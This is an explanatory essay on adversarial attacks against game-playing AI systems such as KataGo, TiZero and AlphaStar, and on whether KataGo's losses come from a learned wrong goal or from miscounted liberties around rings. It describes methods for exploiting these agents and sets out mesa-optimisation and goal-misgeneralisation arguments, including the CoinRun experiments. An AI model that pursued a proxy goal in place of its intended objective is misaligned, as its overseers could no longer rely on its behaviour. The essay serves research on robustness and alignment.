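In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues tested for weaknesses without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program then made an obvious mistake.

The difficulty is to define a stone that makes no difference. Lan and colleagues used a strong program with 800 simulations (playouts) as an examiner, and called a move $a$ in position $s$ meaningless if it was worth no more than a pass:

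$$|V(s)-V(F(s,a))|\le\eta$$

Here $V$ is the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning, $F(s,a)$ is the position after the move and a pass by the other side, and $\eta$ is a small threshold. The added stones also had to lie inside one player's territory, where a human can easily see that they are pointless. These stones could mislead the examiner too, so it had to consider the move that had been best before they were added. An attack succeeded if the victim chose a good move in the original position and a much worse one in the altered position.

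With two added stones, the attack worked on more than 90% of positions when programs did not search. KataGo with 50 simulations made a losing move in 58% of the games taken from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. In one game, KataGo could have killed a white group and gained a large area, but after the attack it saved four of its own stones instead. Amateur players reviewed a sample of the successful attacks and in 90% of cases agreed that the program's move was obviously inferior.

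Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could carry out this attack, because it adds a stone of each colour and one of them belongs to the victim. An attacker who could choose the victim's moves could simply make it resign. They also point out that the network receives the recent moves as input. The altered history implies that KataGo has just played a poor move, which would rarely happen in its training games, so the history may have contributed to the error as well as the stones. The attack still shows that KataGo's judgement of a fight can depend on stones unrelated to the fight. But 50 simulations is fewer than the 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo becomes superhuman, and more search generally made the attack harder.

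Lan and colleagues, for their part, were among those who dismissed the pass attack because it depends on computer scoring.

Neural Go programs had known weaknesses before any of these attacks. The standard example is the ladder, in which one player repeatedly reduces a group to its last liberty and the other extends the group to gain another. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge or a friendly stone. A beginner can follow the pattern, but a program must either search dozens of moves ahead or connect a fight in one corner with a stone in the opposite one. KataGo's network has an extra input that marks stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo's changes to the AlphaZero design protect it from some of these weaknesses.

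Other blind spots involve brilliant moves to which the policy head gives almost no probability. Lan and colleagues don't count these as adversarial examples, because the losing move still looks reasonable to an amateur who knows the answer. Strong human players also go wrong in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening, so it belongs with these hard cases rather than with failures a novice could have avoided, such as losing a ring of stones.

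### Football from unusual positions

In Google Research Football, a simulated game with eleven players a side, the strongest learned program was TiZero, which had trained for 45 days on a large computing system. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for starting positions from which it plays badly. Their method, MADRID, compares TiZero with a collection of reference programs: 48 versions saved during its own training and three simple bots that come with the game. The score of a position $\theta$ for a reference program $\pi_R$ is

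$$V^{\theta}(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^{\theta}(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

where $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $V^\theta$ is the average result for the first program named, with 1 for scoring the next goal, −1 for conceding it and 0 for neither. Suppose a simple bot scores against TiZero in three of four attempts from some position, and nobody scores in the fourth. If TiZero in the same place scores once and concedes once in four attempts, the position gets a score of 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. This comparison excludes positions that are merely hopeless, because a hopeless position would be bad for the bot too.

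The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each reference program, keeps the worst position found with the ball in each cell. It then shifts the players and the ball by small random amounts and keeps any position with a higher score. Each score comes from only four attempts, so the search probably kept some positions because of luck.

Samvelyan and colleagues found positions in which TiZero did worse than weaker programs. It was ineffective near the opponent's goal, got caught offside or scored own goals. As with the added stones, a real opponent might never be able to create such a position, but both teams play by the normal rules from that point on. TiZero had beaten earlier learned programs by a large margin, but that doesn't establish how it would do against skilled humans.

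### Exploiters as training partners

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the game's top rank, Grandmaster, in 2019. DeepMind expected ordinary self-play to leave weaknesses, so it trained AlphaStar in a league that included main exploiters, programs whose only task was to beat the current main program. The main program then trained against them as well as against itself. The exploiters faced versions that were still learning, so their wins do not measure how exploitable the finished program was.

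Finding weaknesses this way is harder in cooperative games, because an adversary can minimise the shared reward by refusing to cooperate, and this reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the adversary's strategy to be the best response to at least one strategy that a partner might use. In the paper's example, a victim always plays A. An unrestricted adversary chooses a move that gives both players −1 whatever the victim does. The restricted adversary has to choose a move that would have worked well if the victim had played B. This shows that the victim can't work with partners who expect B, a fault it can reduce by mixing A and B. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the requirement changes nothing, because an adversary that exploits the victim as fully as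 possible is already playing a best response to it.

### Why equilibrium methods in poker give a guarantee

Poker researchers have long measured how a program would do against its worst possible opponent, and the standard training methods in poker aim at that directly. They rely on regret, which is how much more a player could have won on average by using the best single strategy throughout. Let $u$ be the first player's payoff, $\bar u$ its average over all rounds of training, and $\bar\pi_1$ and $\bar\pi_2$ the players' average strategies (mixtures that pick one of the past strategies at random before each game). The two regrets are

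$$R_1=\max_{\pi}u(\pi,\bar\pi_2)-\bar u,\qquad R_2=\bar u-\min_{\pi}u(\bar\pi_1,\pi)$$

When we add them, $\bar u$ cancels:

$$R_1+R_2=\max_{\pi}u(\pi,\bar\pi_2)-\min_{\pi}u(\bar\pi_1,\pi)$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitability. If training drives both regrets towards zero, no opponent can gain much against either average strategy. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the best-known of these methods, reduces regret by tracking it for every available action at every decision point, including actions that currently look bad.

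AlphaZero's self-play isn't guaranteed to produce an unexploitable strategy, because it keeps only the latest strategy and rarely tries moves it rates as bad. Rock-paper-scissors shows why averaging over past strategies matters. If two players always choose the best reply to each other's last move, they cycle through the three options forever. An opponent who knew a player's next move could win every game. But each player uses each option a third of the time on average, and nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random in those proportions.

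The poker guarantee holds only if the program's solution covers the whole game. Two-player limit hold'em has about $10^{14}$ decision points, few enough for researchers to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. No-limit hold'em has about $10^{160}$, so programs have often solved a simplified version with only a few bet sizes, and the guarantee covers only that version. Timbers and colleagues cite tests in which the estimated loss of one fixed no-limit program ranged from 496 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, depending on which bet sizes the attacker considered. Folding every hand would lose 750. Go is larger still, so a program can't cover the whole game there either.

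Researchers have also combined equilibrium methods with neural networks. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents Nash-DQN and a version that adds an exploiter. The work also tests the exploitability of agents trained on FightLadder, a two-player video game. The proof above does not apply unchanged to such systems, because their networks only approximate the proof's payoffs.

### How far the pattern extends

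The attacks differ in how strong the victim was and in what the attacker controlled:

| Victim | Strength | What the attacker controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid runner | Below human level | The opposing robot | Adversary won 86% of games |
| AlphaZero replica, 800 visits | At least a top-200 professional | The opponent's moves | Adversary won 65% of games |
| KataGo, 50 simulations | Below the level estimated to be superhuman | Two extra stones | Losing move in 58% of games |
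| TiZero | Best learned football program of its time | The starting position | Weaker programs did better from some positions |

All four victims learned at least partly through self-play and did well against the opponents they normally met. Network design seems to matter less, since a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, is also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Only the AlphaZero replica both played at professional strength and faced an attacker limited to legal moves. Its owners have not released it, so outsiders cannot check whether it misjudges rings as KataGo does.

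Chess has no well-documented counterpart to the cyclic attack. Chess programs may be more robust, or researchers may have put less effort into attacking them. A failed attack would not settle which explanation is right, because it gives only a weak lower bound on exploitability. Researchers are also less likely to publish failed attacks.

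## The view that the program learned to pursue something other than winning

A successful attack shows that a program chooses losing moves in certain positions, but not whether it was working towards a win when it chose them. On one view, training gave the program a goal other than winning, and pursuing that goal produces wins against ordinary opponents and losses against the adversary. Nobody appears to have argued in print that this is true of Go programs, but various people have defended the separate steps of an argument for it. In one simple video game, agents clearly did learn to head for the wrong thing.

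### Why training can leave a wrong goal in place

The general argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what people designed a system to do from what the system itself works towards. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because although a designer searched for a shape that would keep water in a bottle, the cap itself does no searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good network parameters, but the network it produces may or may not be one.

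If the network is an optimiser, its objective is whatever training happened to find. On the simplifying assumption that the network always finds the best policy for its own objective, the relationship is

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big),\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the behaviour they produce, $O_{\text{base}}$ for the specified objective and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ for the learned one. Training compares parameters only by how well $\pi_\theta$ scores on $O_{\text{base}}$. Two learned objectives that lead to the same behaviour throughout training therefore get the same score, and the first expression does not favour the right one.

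Suppose an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of these mazes. They lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, which the agent doesn't encounter until after training.

In that example, the training data don't contain the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Even when the data do contain it, it may not help. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp, the delay before the reward shows that the lamp matters rather than the button press. But an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises lamplight, so training doesn't favour either goal.

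Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a program may learn a stand-in of this kind because it can be simpler to represent than the real objective and take less computation to act on. Their example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. A child who cared only about that would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation. In Go, the final result may depend on hundreds of moves that nobody has played yet, while large, well-connected groups are already visible on the board.

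### The argument applied to KataGo

For KataGo the argument can run as follows:

1. Training judges the value head on positions from self-play, so it doesn't correct an evaluation that departs from the truth only in other positions. This is the general claim of Hubinger and colleagues, applied to one output of the network.
2. The value head steers play. In unfinished positions, the tree search favours moves mainly because the value head rates the resulting positions highly. This follows from the designs that Silver and colleagues and Wu published.
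3. The value head rates some lost positions as won. Wang and colleagues measured such errors in the pass attack, and Wu suggested that networks of this kind also judge rings badly.
4. What steers play is therefore something that usually coincides with winning, and not winning itself.

AlphaZero's training loss illustrates how weak the correction could be. Suppose one training position in a thousand is lost, but the value head confidently rates it as a win. The squared error there is $(-1-1)^2=4$, so these positions add only 0.004 to the average. In an evenly balanced position, even the best possible estimate of 0 has an error of 1, because the game will end in +1 or −1. Fixing the misjudged positions would barely reduce the average error, and would not reduce it at all if they never came up in training. An adversary, however, can try to bring one about in every game.

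This argument has the advantage of not depending on a second, hidden search inside the network. Programmers wrote KataGo's search, so it is already an optimiser in the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues. They mention Go programs as an example of hand-written search combined with learned heuristics, and suggest that this design reduces the benefit of learning another search.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider designs in which a model learns to predict the specified objective and a hand-written search algorithm then uses its predictions. KataGo's value head comes close to this. The design removes one source of wrong goals, because training penalises a false prediction even if it leads to good play. A value head that tracked a proxy for winning would still have to predict wins correctly in training. But they add that the training data still don't determine what the model will predict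 in unfamiliar situations, so the problem in the first premise remains.

It is unclear what the conclusion shows, because any program with an imperfect evaluation satisfies the three premises. A chess program that counts a queen as nine pawns will lose some games because of that rule, but most people would say it was trying to win with a crude estimate. Hubinger and colleagues themselves distinguish a system with the wrong objective from one that has the right objective and makes mistakes. The premises don't establish which kind of system KataGo is.

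Someone who holds the wrong-goal view could reply that the distinction means little for the search. In an unfinished position, the search can estimate who will win only through the network, so it can pursue only what the value head tracks. This reply is good for the opening and the middle of the game, but less convincing near the end, where the search can take results from the scoring code. That is probably why a little search stopped the pass attack.

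### From near-miss concepts to near-miss goals

Another argument for this view came up in online discussion of the cyclic attack. Some AI researchers hold that certain concepts are natural, meaning that any learner that studies the same world will learn them. If "tree" is natural, learners shouldn't settle on a slightly different concept that agrees with it for almost all trees. One commenter thought KataGo was strong evidence against this. Liberties have an exact definition in a game with very few rules, and KataGo had millions of games to learn from. Yet it seemed to have learned a concept extremely close to liberties that gives the right answer in nearly all normal play, and a much weaker opponent could turn the differences into a winning strategy.

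The commenter's argument depends on the hypothesis that KataGo miscounts liberties around a ring. One reply was that the near-miss concept may be easier for a network to compute than the real one, and that ordinary games contain too few large rings to offset this. That would make KataGo's error unsurprising, but it gives little reason to hope that learners will find the right concept by themselves. Another reply was that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept but was not robust in edge cases. Asking whether this is a different concept or a faulty version of the right one is much the same as asking whether it is a wrong goal or a mistake.

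A network that represents a goal has to build it from the concepts it has, so an error in a concept can carry over into the goal. Suppose the network represents "winning" as holding more of the board with groups that the opponent can't capture. If it is wrong about which groups the opponent can capture, it is also wrong about what counts as winning in those positions. Hubinger and colleagues call this possibility approximate alignment, meaning that the learned objective matches the specified one except for an error that arises because the network has to represent the objective for itself. They expect larger networks to have less of this error, but they present it as a theoretical category and give no example from a real system.

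The argument makes it plausible that a program could learn a goal close to winning but different from it, and it explains why good results in ordinary games would not rule this out. But it assumes that the network represents winning as a goal. If the network only estimates results for the search, a flawed concept of liberties gives a flawed estimate, which explains the weakness without reference to goals.

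### The dispute over scoring rules

When the pass attack was the only known attack, some online commenters had a more specific idea of what KataGo was aiming at. They said KataGo exists mainly for human players, who don't bother to capture dead stones. Its developers had modified the computer rules to bring them closer to human practice. By human scoring, KataGo had won the games that the researchers counted as losses. One commenter considered this a success for AI alignment, because KataGo had played for what people care about in Go instead of following the rules that are easy for a computer to score.

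If these commenters were right, the pass attack would be an odd case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the learned goal was more sensible than the one used to score the games.

One of Wang's co-authors replied that they had trained the adversary under rules that KataGo's training had used. KataGo supports several rulesets that count both stones and territory, and the co-author said it would not have won the sample games under any of them. The developers' modification for pass-alive territory did not apply to those games. One critic who had blamed a mismatch between the rules looked up the definition of pass-alive and withdrew the objection. KataGo also has a setting that makes it pass sooner, as a courtesy to human opponents, but the researchers had turned it off.

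A narrower disagreement remained over whether KataGo's training had made it aware of the rule, as the co-author said. Another commenter answered that such positions may have been so rare in training that the network had little chance to learn about them, and that only the search applied the rule reliably. Both could be true. The network could safely ignore hopeless stones inside pass-alive territory, and it may have learned to ignore hopeless stones in general. That would resemble the agent in the maze with red doors, since the two rules give the same result in most games but not in the adversary's.

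The complete program, however, doesn't play for a win by human scoring. KataGo stopped passing once it had enough search visits to see the result of a second pass, and under human scoring it would have had no reason to stop. Since the search gets that result from the scoring code, this shows what the search pursues but not what the network alone had learned.

### A wrong goal in a simple video game

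The best evidence that training can produce a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left and must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. In this version, an agent whose goal is the coin behaves the same way as one whose goal is the right-hand end.

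In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but the coin's position had not varied. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents did far better.

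Like KataGo's network, the agent's network has two outputs: a policy that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates future reward. The researchers tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next they made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic should have stopped there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

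The policy had therefore learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the end wall, but neither had learned about the coin. If something similar happened in KataGo, it might have no single learned objective, since its policy head and value head could each be aimed at something different other than winning. The comparison is limited because the CoinRun agent chooses its actions using only its policy, while KataGo's search also uses the value head before every move.

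Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with the same amount of training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. Armstrong and colleagues thought the agent was probably just better at surviving and so ran into more coins. In one level it went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

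They then tried to correct the goal without giving the agent any reward in the new levels. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared images from 50 new levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and it produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the coin goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of both candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. Outsiders can't properly check a proprietary method, but the result fits the idea that the original training data was compatible with both goals, and that very little extra information could be enough to choose between them.

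An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal matches the right one only imperfectly during training. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless.

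### How close KataGo comes to these cases

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from a breakdown of skill. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that a system takes: that it was pursuing some reward $R$, or that it was following some fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what it observes. Averaged over all the candidates, the probabilities of the path are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

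where the two $\eta$ terms say how plausible each candidate was beforehand. If the system scores badly and the first probability is higher, it counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system was pursuing a goal when it walked reliably to the place where its target used to be. For one that wandered at random until it stumbled on a memorised route, the probability was about 0.07. The researchers acknowledge that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments, so nobody could apply the test to a game of Go as it stands.

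Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that is easier to apply. In the new situation, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. They illustrate this with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers substituted a guide that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. The agent also failed when they instead turned its view upside down, but that failure does not count as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did not competently pursue another goal.

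KataGo plays well over most of the board while the adversary surrounds its ring, so its losses don't look like the upside-down case. But they don't clearly match the other case either. Shah and colleagues looked for examples in which the system does almost as well as possible at some non-trivial task, such as following the guide. In CoinRun that task is getting to the right-hand end. Nobody seems to have named a task that KataGo performs nearly perfectly while it loses the ring. Saying that KataGo maximises its value head's estimate doesn't help, because this would be true of the search whatever the value head had learned. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

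Even a clear match would not show that the network contains a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition explicitly doesn't require one, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate the kind of learned search that Hubinger and colleagues described. The CoinRun agent may have learned just to run right, without representing the end of the level as something to reach.

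## The view that the program aims to win and misjudges the position

Another explanation is that KataGo plays to win throughout and loses because it misjudges one fact, whether its opponent can capture the ring. Given that mistake, the rest of its play makes sense, because the move that would save the ring looks like a wasted turn.

A program that aims to win but misjudges the position should play correctly once it has a better estimate, and Wang and colleagues came close to testing this. Their expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the cyclic-adversary, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then let KataGo search those positions for longer. It preferred a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. The network and the utility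 stayed the same, so the better moves must have come from looking further ahead, where the capture is easier to detect.

However, this result applies to the complete program, not to the network alone, and more search doesn't always help. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when given a billion. Part of the reason is that the fully trained adversary sets longer traps. In its games against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search.

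### How a network could miscount liberties

The search needs so many visits because the network's initial estimate is badly wrong. David Wu, KataGo's author, proposed an explanation in an online discussion of the attack, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested part of it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

KataGo's convolutional network keeps a list of numbers for every point on the board. Each layer recalculates the numbers at a point from those in the three-by-three square around it. Information therefore moves only one point per layer, except through layers that summarise the whole board, which are poorly suited to tracking which stones are connected. To count a large group's liberties, the network has to carry information along the group over dozens of layers. Training adjusts each layer separately, so one layer can't reuse a procedure that another has learned.

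Wu compared this to the children's game of telephone. He thought training could easily arrive at a method in which each layer passes running counts of liberties along the group in every direction. Suppose a stone has one liberty to its north and receives a count of 3 from the stones to its east. The network adds the two and passes 4 to the west. If the count from the west is 1, it passes 2 to the east. Counts don't cross onto stones of the other colour. If the group branches but never loops back on itself, every path ends and the totals are correct.

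On a ring, the counts can keep going round. They don't record which liberties they already include, so the network adds the same ones again on each lap. In *Ars Technica article about go*, luigi quoted a forum post in which Wu explained this more simply. The method is roughly to start anywhere on a group and follow it in every direction, counting eyes and liberties until each path ends. On a large ring no path ends, so everything is counted two, three or four times. Counting eyes twice could be even worse than counting liberties twice, because a ring with one eye would appear to have two and so to be permanently safe.

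### An example with twelve stones

Suppose twelve connected stones have three liberties, one each next to the 2nd, 6th and 11th stones. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and let $m_i(t)$ be the count at that stone after $t$ layers. For simplicity, the counts travel in one direction only, which on the ring is clockwise. All counts start at zero, and each layer updates them by

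$$m_i(t)=\ell_i+m_{i-1}(t-1)$$

If the stones form a line, nothing comes before stone 1, so $m_0$ is always 0. After twelve layers the count at stone 12 is 3, and more layers don't change it. If the same stones form a ring, stone 12 comes just before stone 1, so $m_0=m_{12}$. After twelve layers the counts have gone round the ring once, and every stone has the correct total of 3. After 24 layers they have gone round twice, and every stone has a total of 6, although the ring still has only three liberties.

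An error of this size can decide a capturing race, in which two groups each try to capture the other first. Suppose the ring and an opposing group have three liberties each and share none. Each side needs three moves to capture the other, so whoever moves first wins, and the ring's owner has to move now. But with a mistaken count of six, the ring seems to win even if the opponent moves first, so playing elsewhere seems safe.

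The opponent then fills one of the ring's liberties. Two are left and the race is lost, but double counting gives four, so the ring still seems safe. Its owner plays elsewhere again, and the opponent fills another liberty. The race looks lost only now, when the ring has one real liberty and a count of two, and the opponent can capture it on the next move.

This is an illustration, and nobody has read such counts out of KataGo's network. A real network can pass information in all directions and has a fixed number of layers, so its totals needn't double exactly. A ring of twelve stones also encloses only three or four points, and Wu's explanation is about much larger rings.

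### Two definitions of the same number

Wu described the problem as a choice between two definitions of a group's liberties. The first is the one in the rules, which takes the set of all empty points next to the group $G$ and counts its members:

$$L(G)=\bigl|\{e : e \text{ is empty and next to a stone of } G\}\bigr|$$

The second is a running sum. It starts at any stone $s$, counts the empty points next to it, and adds the same sum for each neighbouring stone in the group except the stone $p$ that the sum has just come from:

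$$S(s,p)=\ell(s)+\sum_{n\in N(s),\;n\neq p}S(n,s)$$

Here $N(s)$ is the set of neighbouring stones in the same group, and at the starting stone there is no $p$ to leave out. Wu's version also subtracts a penalty when a group touches the same empty point from several sides, because that point would otherwise be counted more than once.

On a ring, the second definition keeps referring back to itself, and a network stops calculating it only because it runs out of layers. The remedy is to keep track of every stone and empty point already counted and skip them. This makes the second definition equivalent to the first, but the network needs extra memory throughout the calculation. Wu pointed out that programmers often make the same mistake. Code that follows connections from item to item is shorter without a check for items it has already visited, and it works until the data contain a loop.

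The first definition is more elegant, but the second is easier to compute. If a network learned the second, further training would do little to replace it. Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason occur in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. If the estimate also holds for self-play, at most about 57,000 of the 56.6 million games used to train the main victim contained such a ring. That is still many games, but a more complicated method would use some of the network's capacity in every game and improve its judgement in fewer than one in a thousand.

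Even when a large ring appears, the wrong method often gives the right answer. In the post that luigi quoted, Wu mentions two-headed dragons, which are ring-shaped groups that live with two false eyes. An eye is false if the stones around it aren't all connected, because the opponent can then capture some of them and destroy the eye. In a two-headed dragon, these stones are connected the long way round the ring, so the false eyes work as real ones. A network that overrates rings will correctly judge such a group to be alive.

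Small loops are far more common. Even four stones in a two-by-two square form a loop, and so do the stones around a one-point eye. Wu didn't expect these to cause trouble, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and the network trains on many examples.

### Editing the board

In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, another thread on the forum where luigi quoted Wu, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know that a network had learned anything about groups, let alone what it had learned wrongly, without examining its internals. Wu answered mainly that he had edited positions and watched how KataGo's predictions changed.

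KataGo predicts who will own each point. Unlike a single win probability, this shows which groups it predicts will survive. Wu added or removed connections, eyes and liberties one at a time and checked the prediction after each change. Across many positions, the large error appeared when he added the connection that closed a ring, but not when he only surrounded a group or changed whether nearby groups lived in ways that shouldn't affect the race.

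He also published three diagrams in which one group surrounds another, but the surrounding group links back to itself only in the first. KataGo misjudged positions like the first but judged the other two kinds correctly, although the inner stones were trapped in those too. It misjudged the first kind whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside.

This is the strongest evidence for the view, because Wu changed the suspected cause and left most of the position alone. It is also evidence against another explanation Go players had suggested, that KataGo treats small surrounded groups as dead by default. The inner group was just as surrounded in the positions that KataGo evaluated correctly. The evidence is weaker because Wu described it informally, without saying how many positions he had tried or how often the pattern failed.

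Older experiments by Wu support the idea that information about a group spreads step by step. Wu trained small networks with too few layers to carry information across the whole board, then looked at their predictions for large groups with one or two eyes. The networks predicted that stones near the eyes would live, but this prediction weakened for stones further along the same group. Under the rules, connected stones live or die together, so the prediction should not vary within a group. These networks failed because information didn't travel far enough, whereas the proposed error on rings comes from information that travels too far. The experiments therefore don't support the double counting itself.

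Wu had also tested other programs in 2020 or 2021, before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudged rings in the same way, and he thought he had found the same error in MiniGo, another independent AlphaZero-type program. So people knew about this error before anyone had used it to win games. The cyclic-adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are consistent with Wu's result, since the adversary was trained only against KataGo and other programs may choose different moves while they are ahead.

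The errors also go in both directions. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, one player noticed that KataGo sometimes failed to kill the adversary's large ring, and instead started a complicated ko or played elsewhere. Another participant, apparently Wu, replied that this was to be expected when the network hadn't learned a concept. Programs that misread ladders, for example, sometimes play out a ladder that doesn't work and sometimes run from one that does.

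An inflated liberty count explains why KataGo fails both to defend its own rings and to attack its opponent's, because it makes any ring look harder to capture. If KataGo neglected its own rings because it had a goal other than their survival, it would have no obvious reason not to attack its opponent's.

### How certain the explanation is

Wu said he was more than 70% confident his account was right in outline. Even if the details were wrong, he thought the main reason was probably the combination of a convolutional network and too few examples. He told RobertJasiek, "Definitely it's not proven!" A colleague had looked briefly at activity inside a KataGo network but hadn't published the results, and Wu described much of his other evidence as guesswork from the outside. Wang and colleagues found activity inside the network that changes when one stone breaks a ring, but this doesn't show what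 the network is counting.

One commenter doubted that miscounting could fully explain the failure, because KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems with inside liberties. Wu replied that this supported his explanation, because if KataGo handles inside liberties without a large ring but fails with one, the ring must be causing the failure. This answers the commenter's objection, but it shows only that rings are the problem. A network could misjudge rings without counting anything twice. For example, it might have learned that large groups with a lot of enclosed space nearly always survive, and have seen too few exceptions.

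There is some evidence against the part of the explanation that depends on convolution. One of Wang's co-authors said that the team had trained convolutional networks in which each layer looked at a larger area, and these were no better on rings. This was a weak test, because the training games came from earlier versions of KataGo, which had the same blind spot. Stronger evidence comes from a Go program that Tseng and colleagues built on a transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. This program also loses to cyclic attacks, so convolution can't be the only cause. The shortage of examples could affect both designs, and a transformer might also learn a rule that works for everything except rings, even if it calculates that rule differently.

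The question of goals depends little on which of these mechanisms is correct, because the view requires only that the network misjudges whether the ring will survive. The edited boards support that claim more directly than they support any particular method of counting.

### What should follow if the view is right

If a miscount of liberties explains KataGo's losses, KataGo should make this kind of blunder only when there is a ring on the board. The cyclic-adversary's results fit this prediction, since it won only on boards where it built a ring. The pass attack doesn't involve rings. Neither does a later attack found by Tseng and colleagues, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and a rule against repeating positions stops it from taking one back. So a miscount can explain the cyclic attack, but KataGo must have other faults.

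Someone who holds this view can attribute each attack to a separate mistake about the game. One participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* observed that every attack known at the time belonged to a clear category, such as passing or rings, and hoped the network could learn these one by one until no obvious ones were left. The network would only need to be roughly right, because search could correct the remaining errors. That may be true, but the view becomes harder to refute if its holders can add a new mistake for every new attack.

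If this view is right, correcting the count should also correct the play, without changing what the program aims for. Ladders are an encouraging precedent. KataGo's networks read basic ladders correctly with the help of an extra input that marks them, and this input only provides information about the board. Adding a similar input that marks groups looping back on themselves would directly test whether the same approach works for rings.

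In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that about 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with rings. Players in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* followed the early results. In one position, the policy head's probability for the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. In another comparison, the latest network found the correct move after roughly 500 visits, while the previous one needed about 5,000.

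The network learned the simplest ring positions first. In the thread RobertJasiek had started, Wu wrote that most of the improvement was in positions only a few moves from the capture, and that the learning would need further networks to spread back to earlier positions. One would expect a mistaken estimate to improve in this order, because the network can't rate the move that begins an attack on a ring as good until it rates the positions a few moves later as winning.

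But this progress doesn't rule out a wrong goal, because extra examples can correct a goal as well as a belief. The *CoinRun* agents had a wrong goal, and they also improved with a few extra examples. The longer searches that Wang and colleagues ran are better evidence on whether the goal is wrong, because they improved KataGo's estimates without retraining it.

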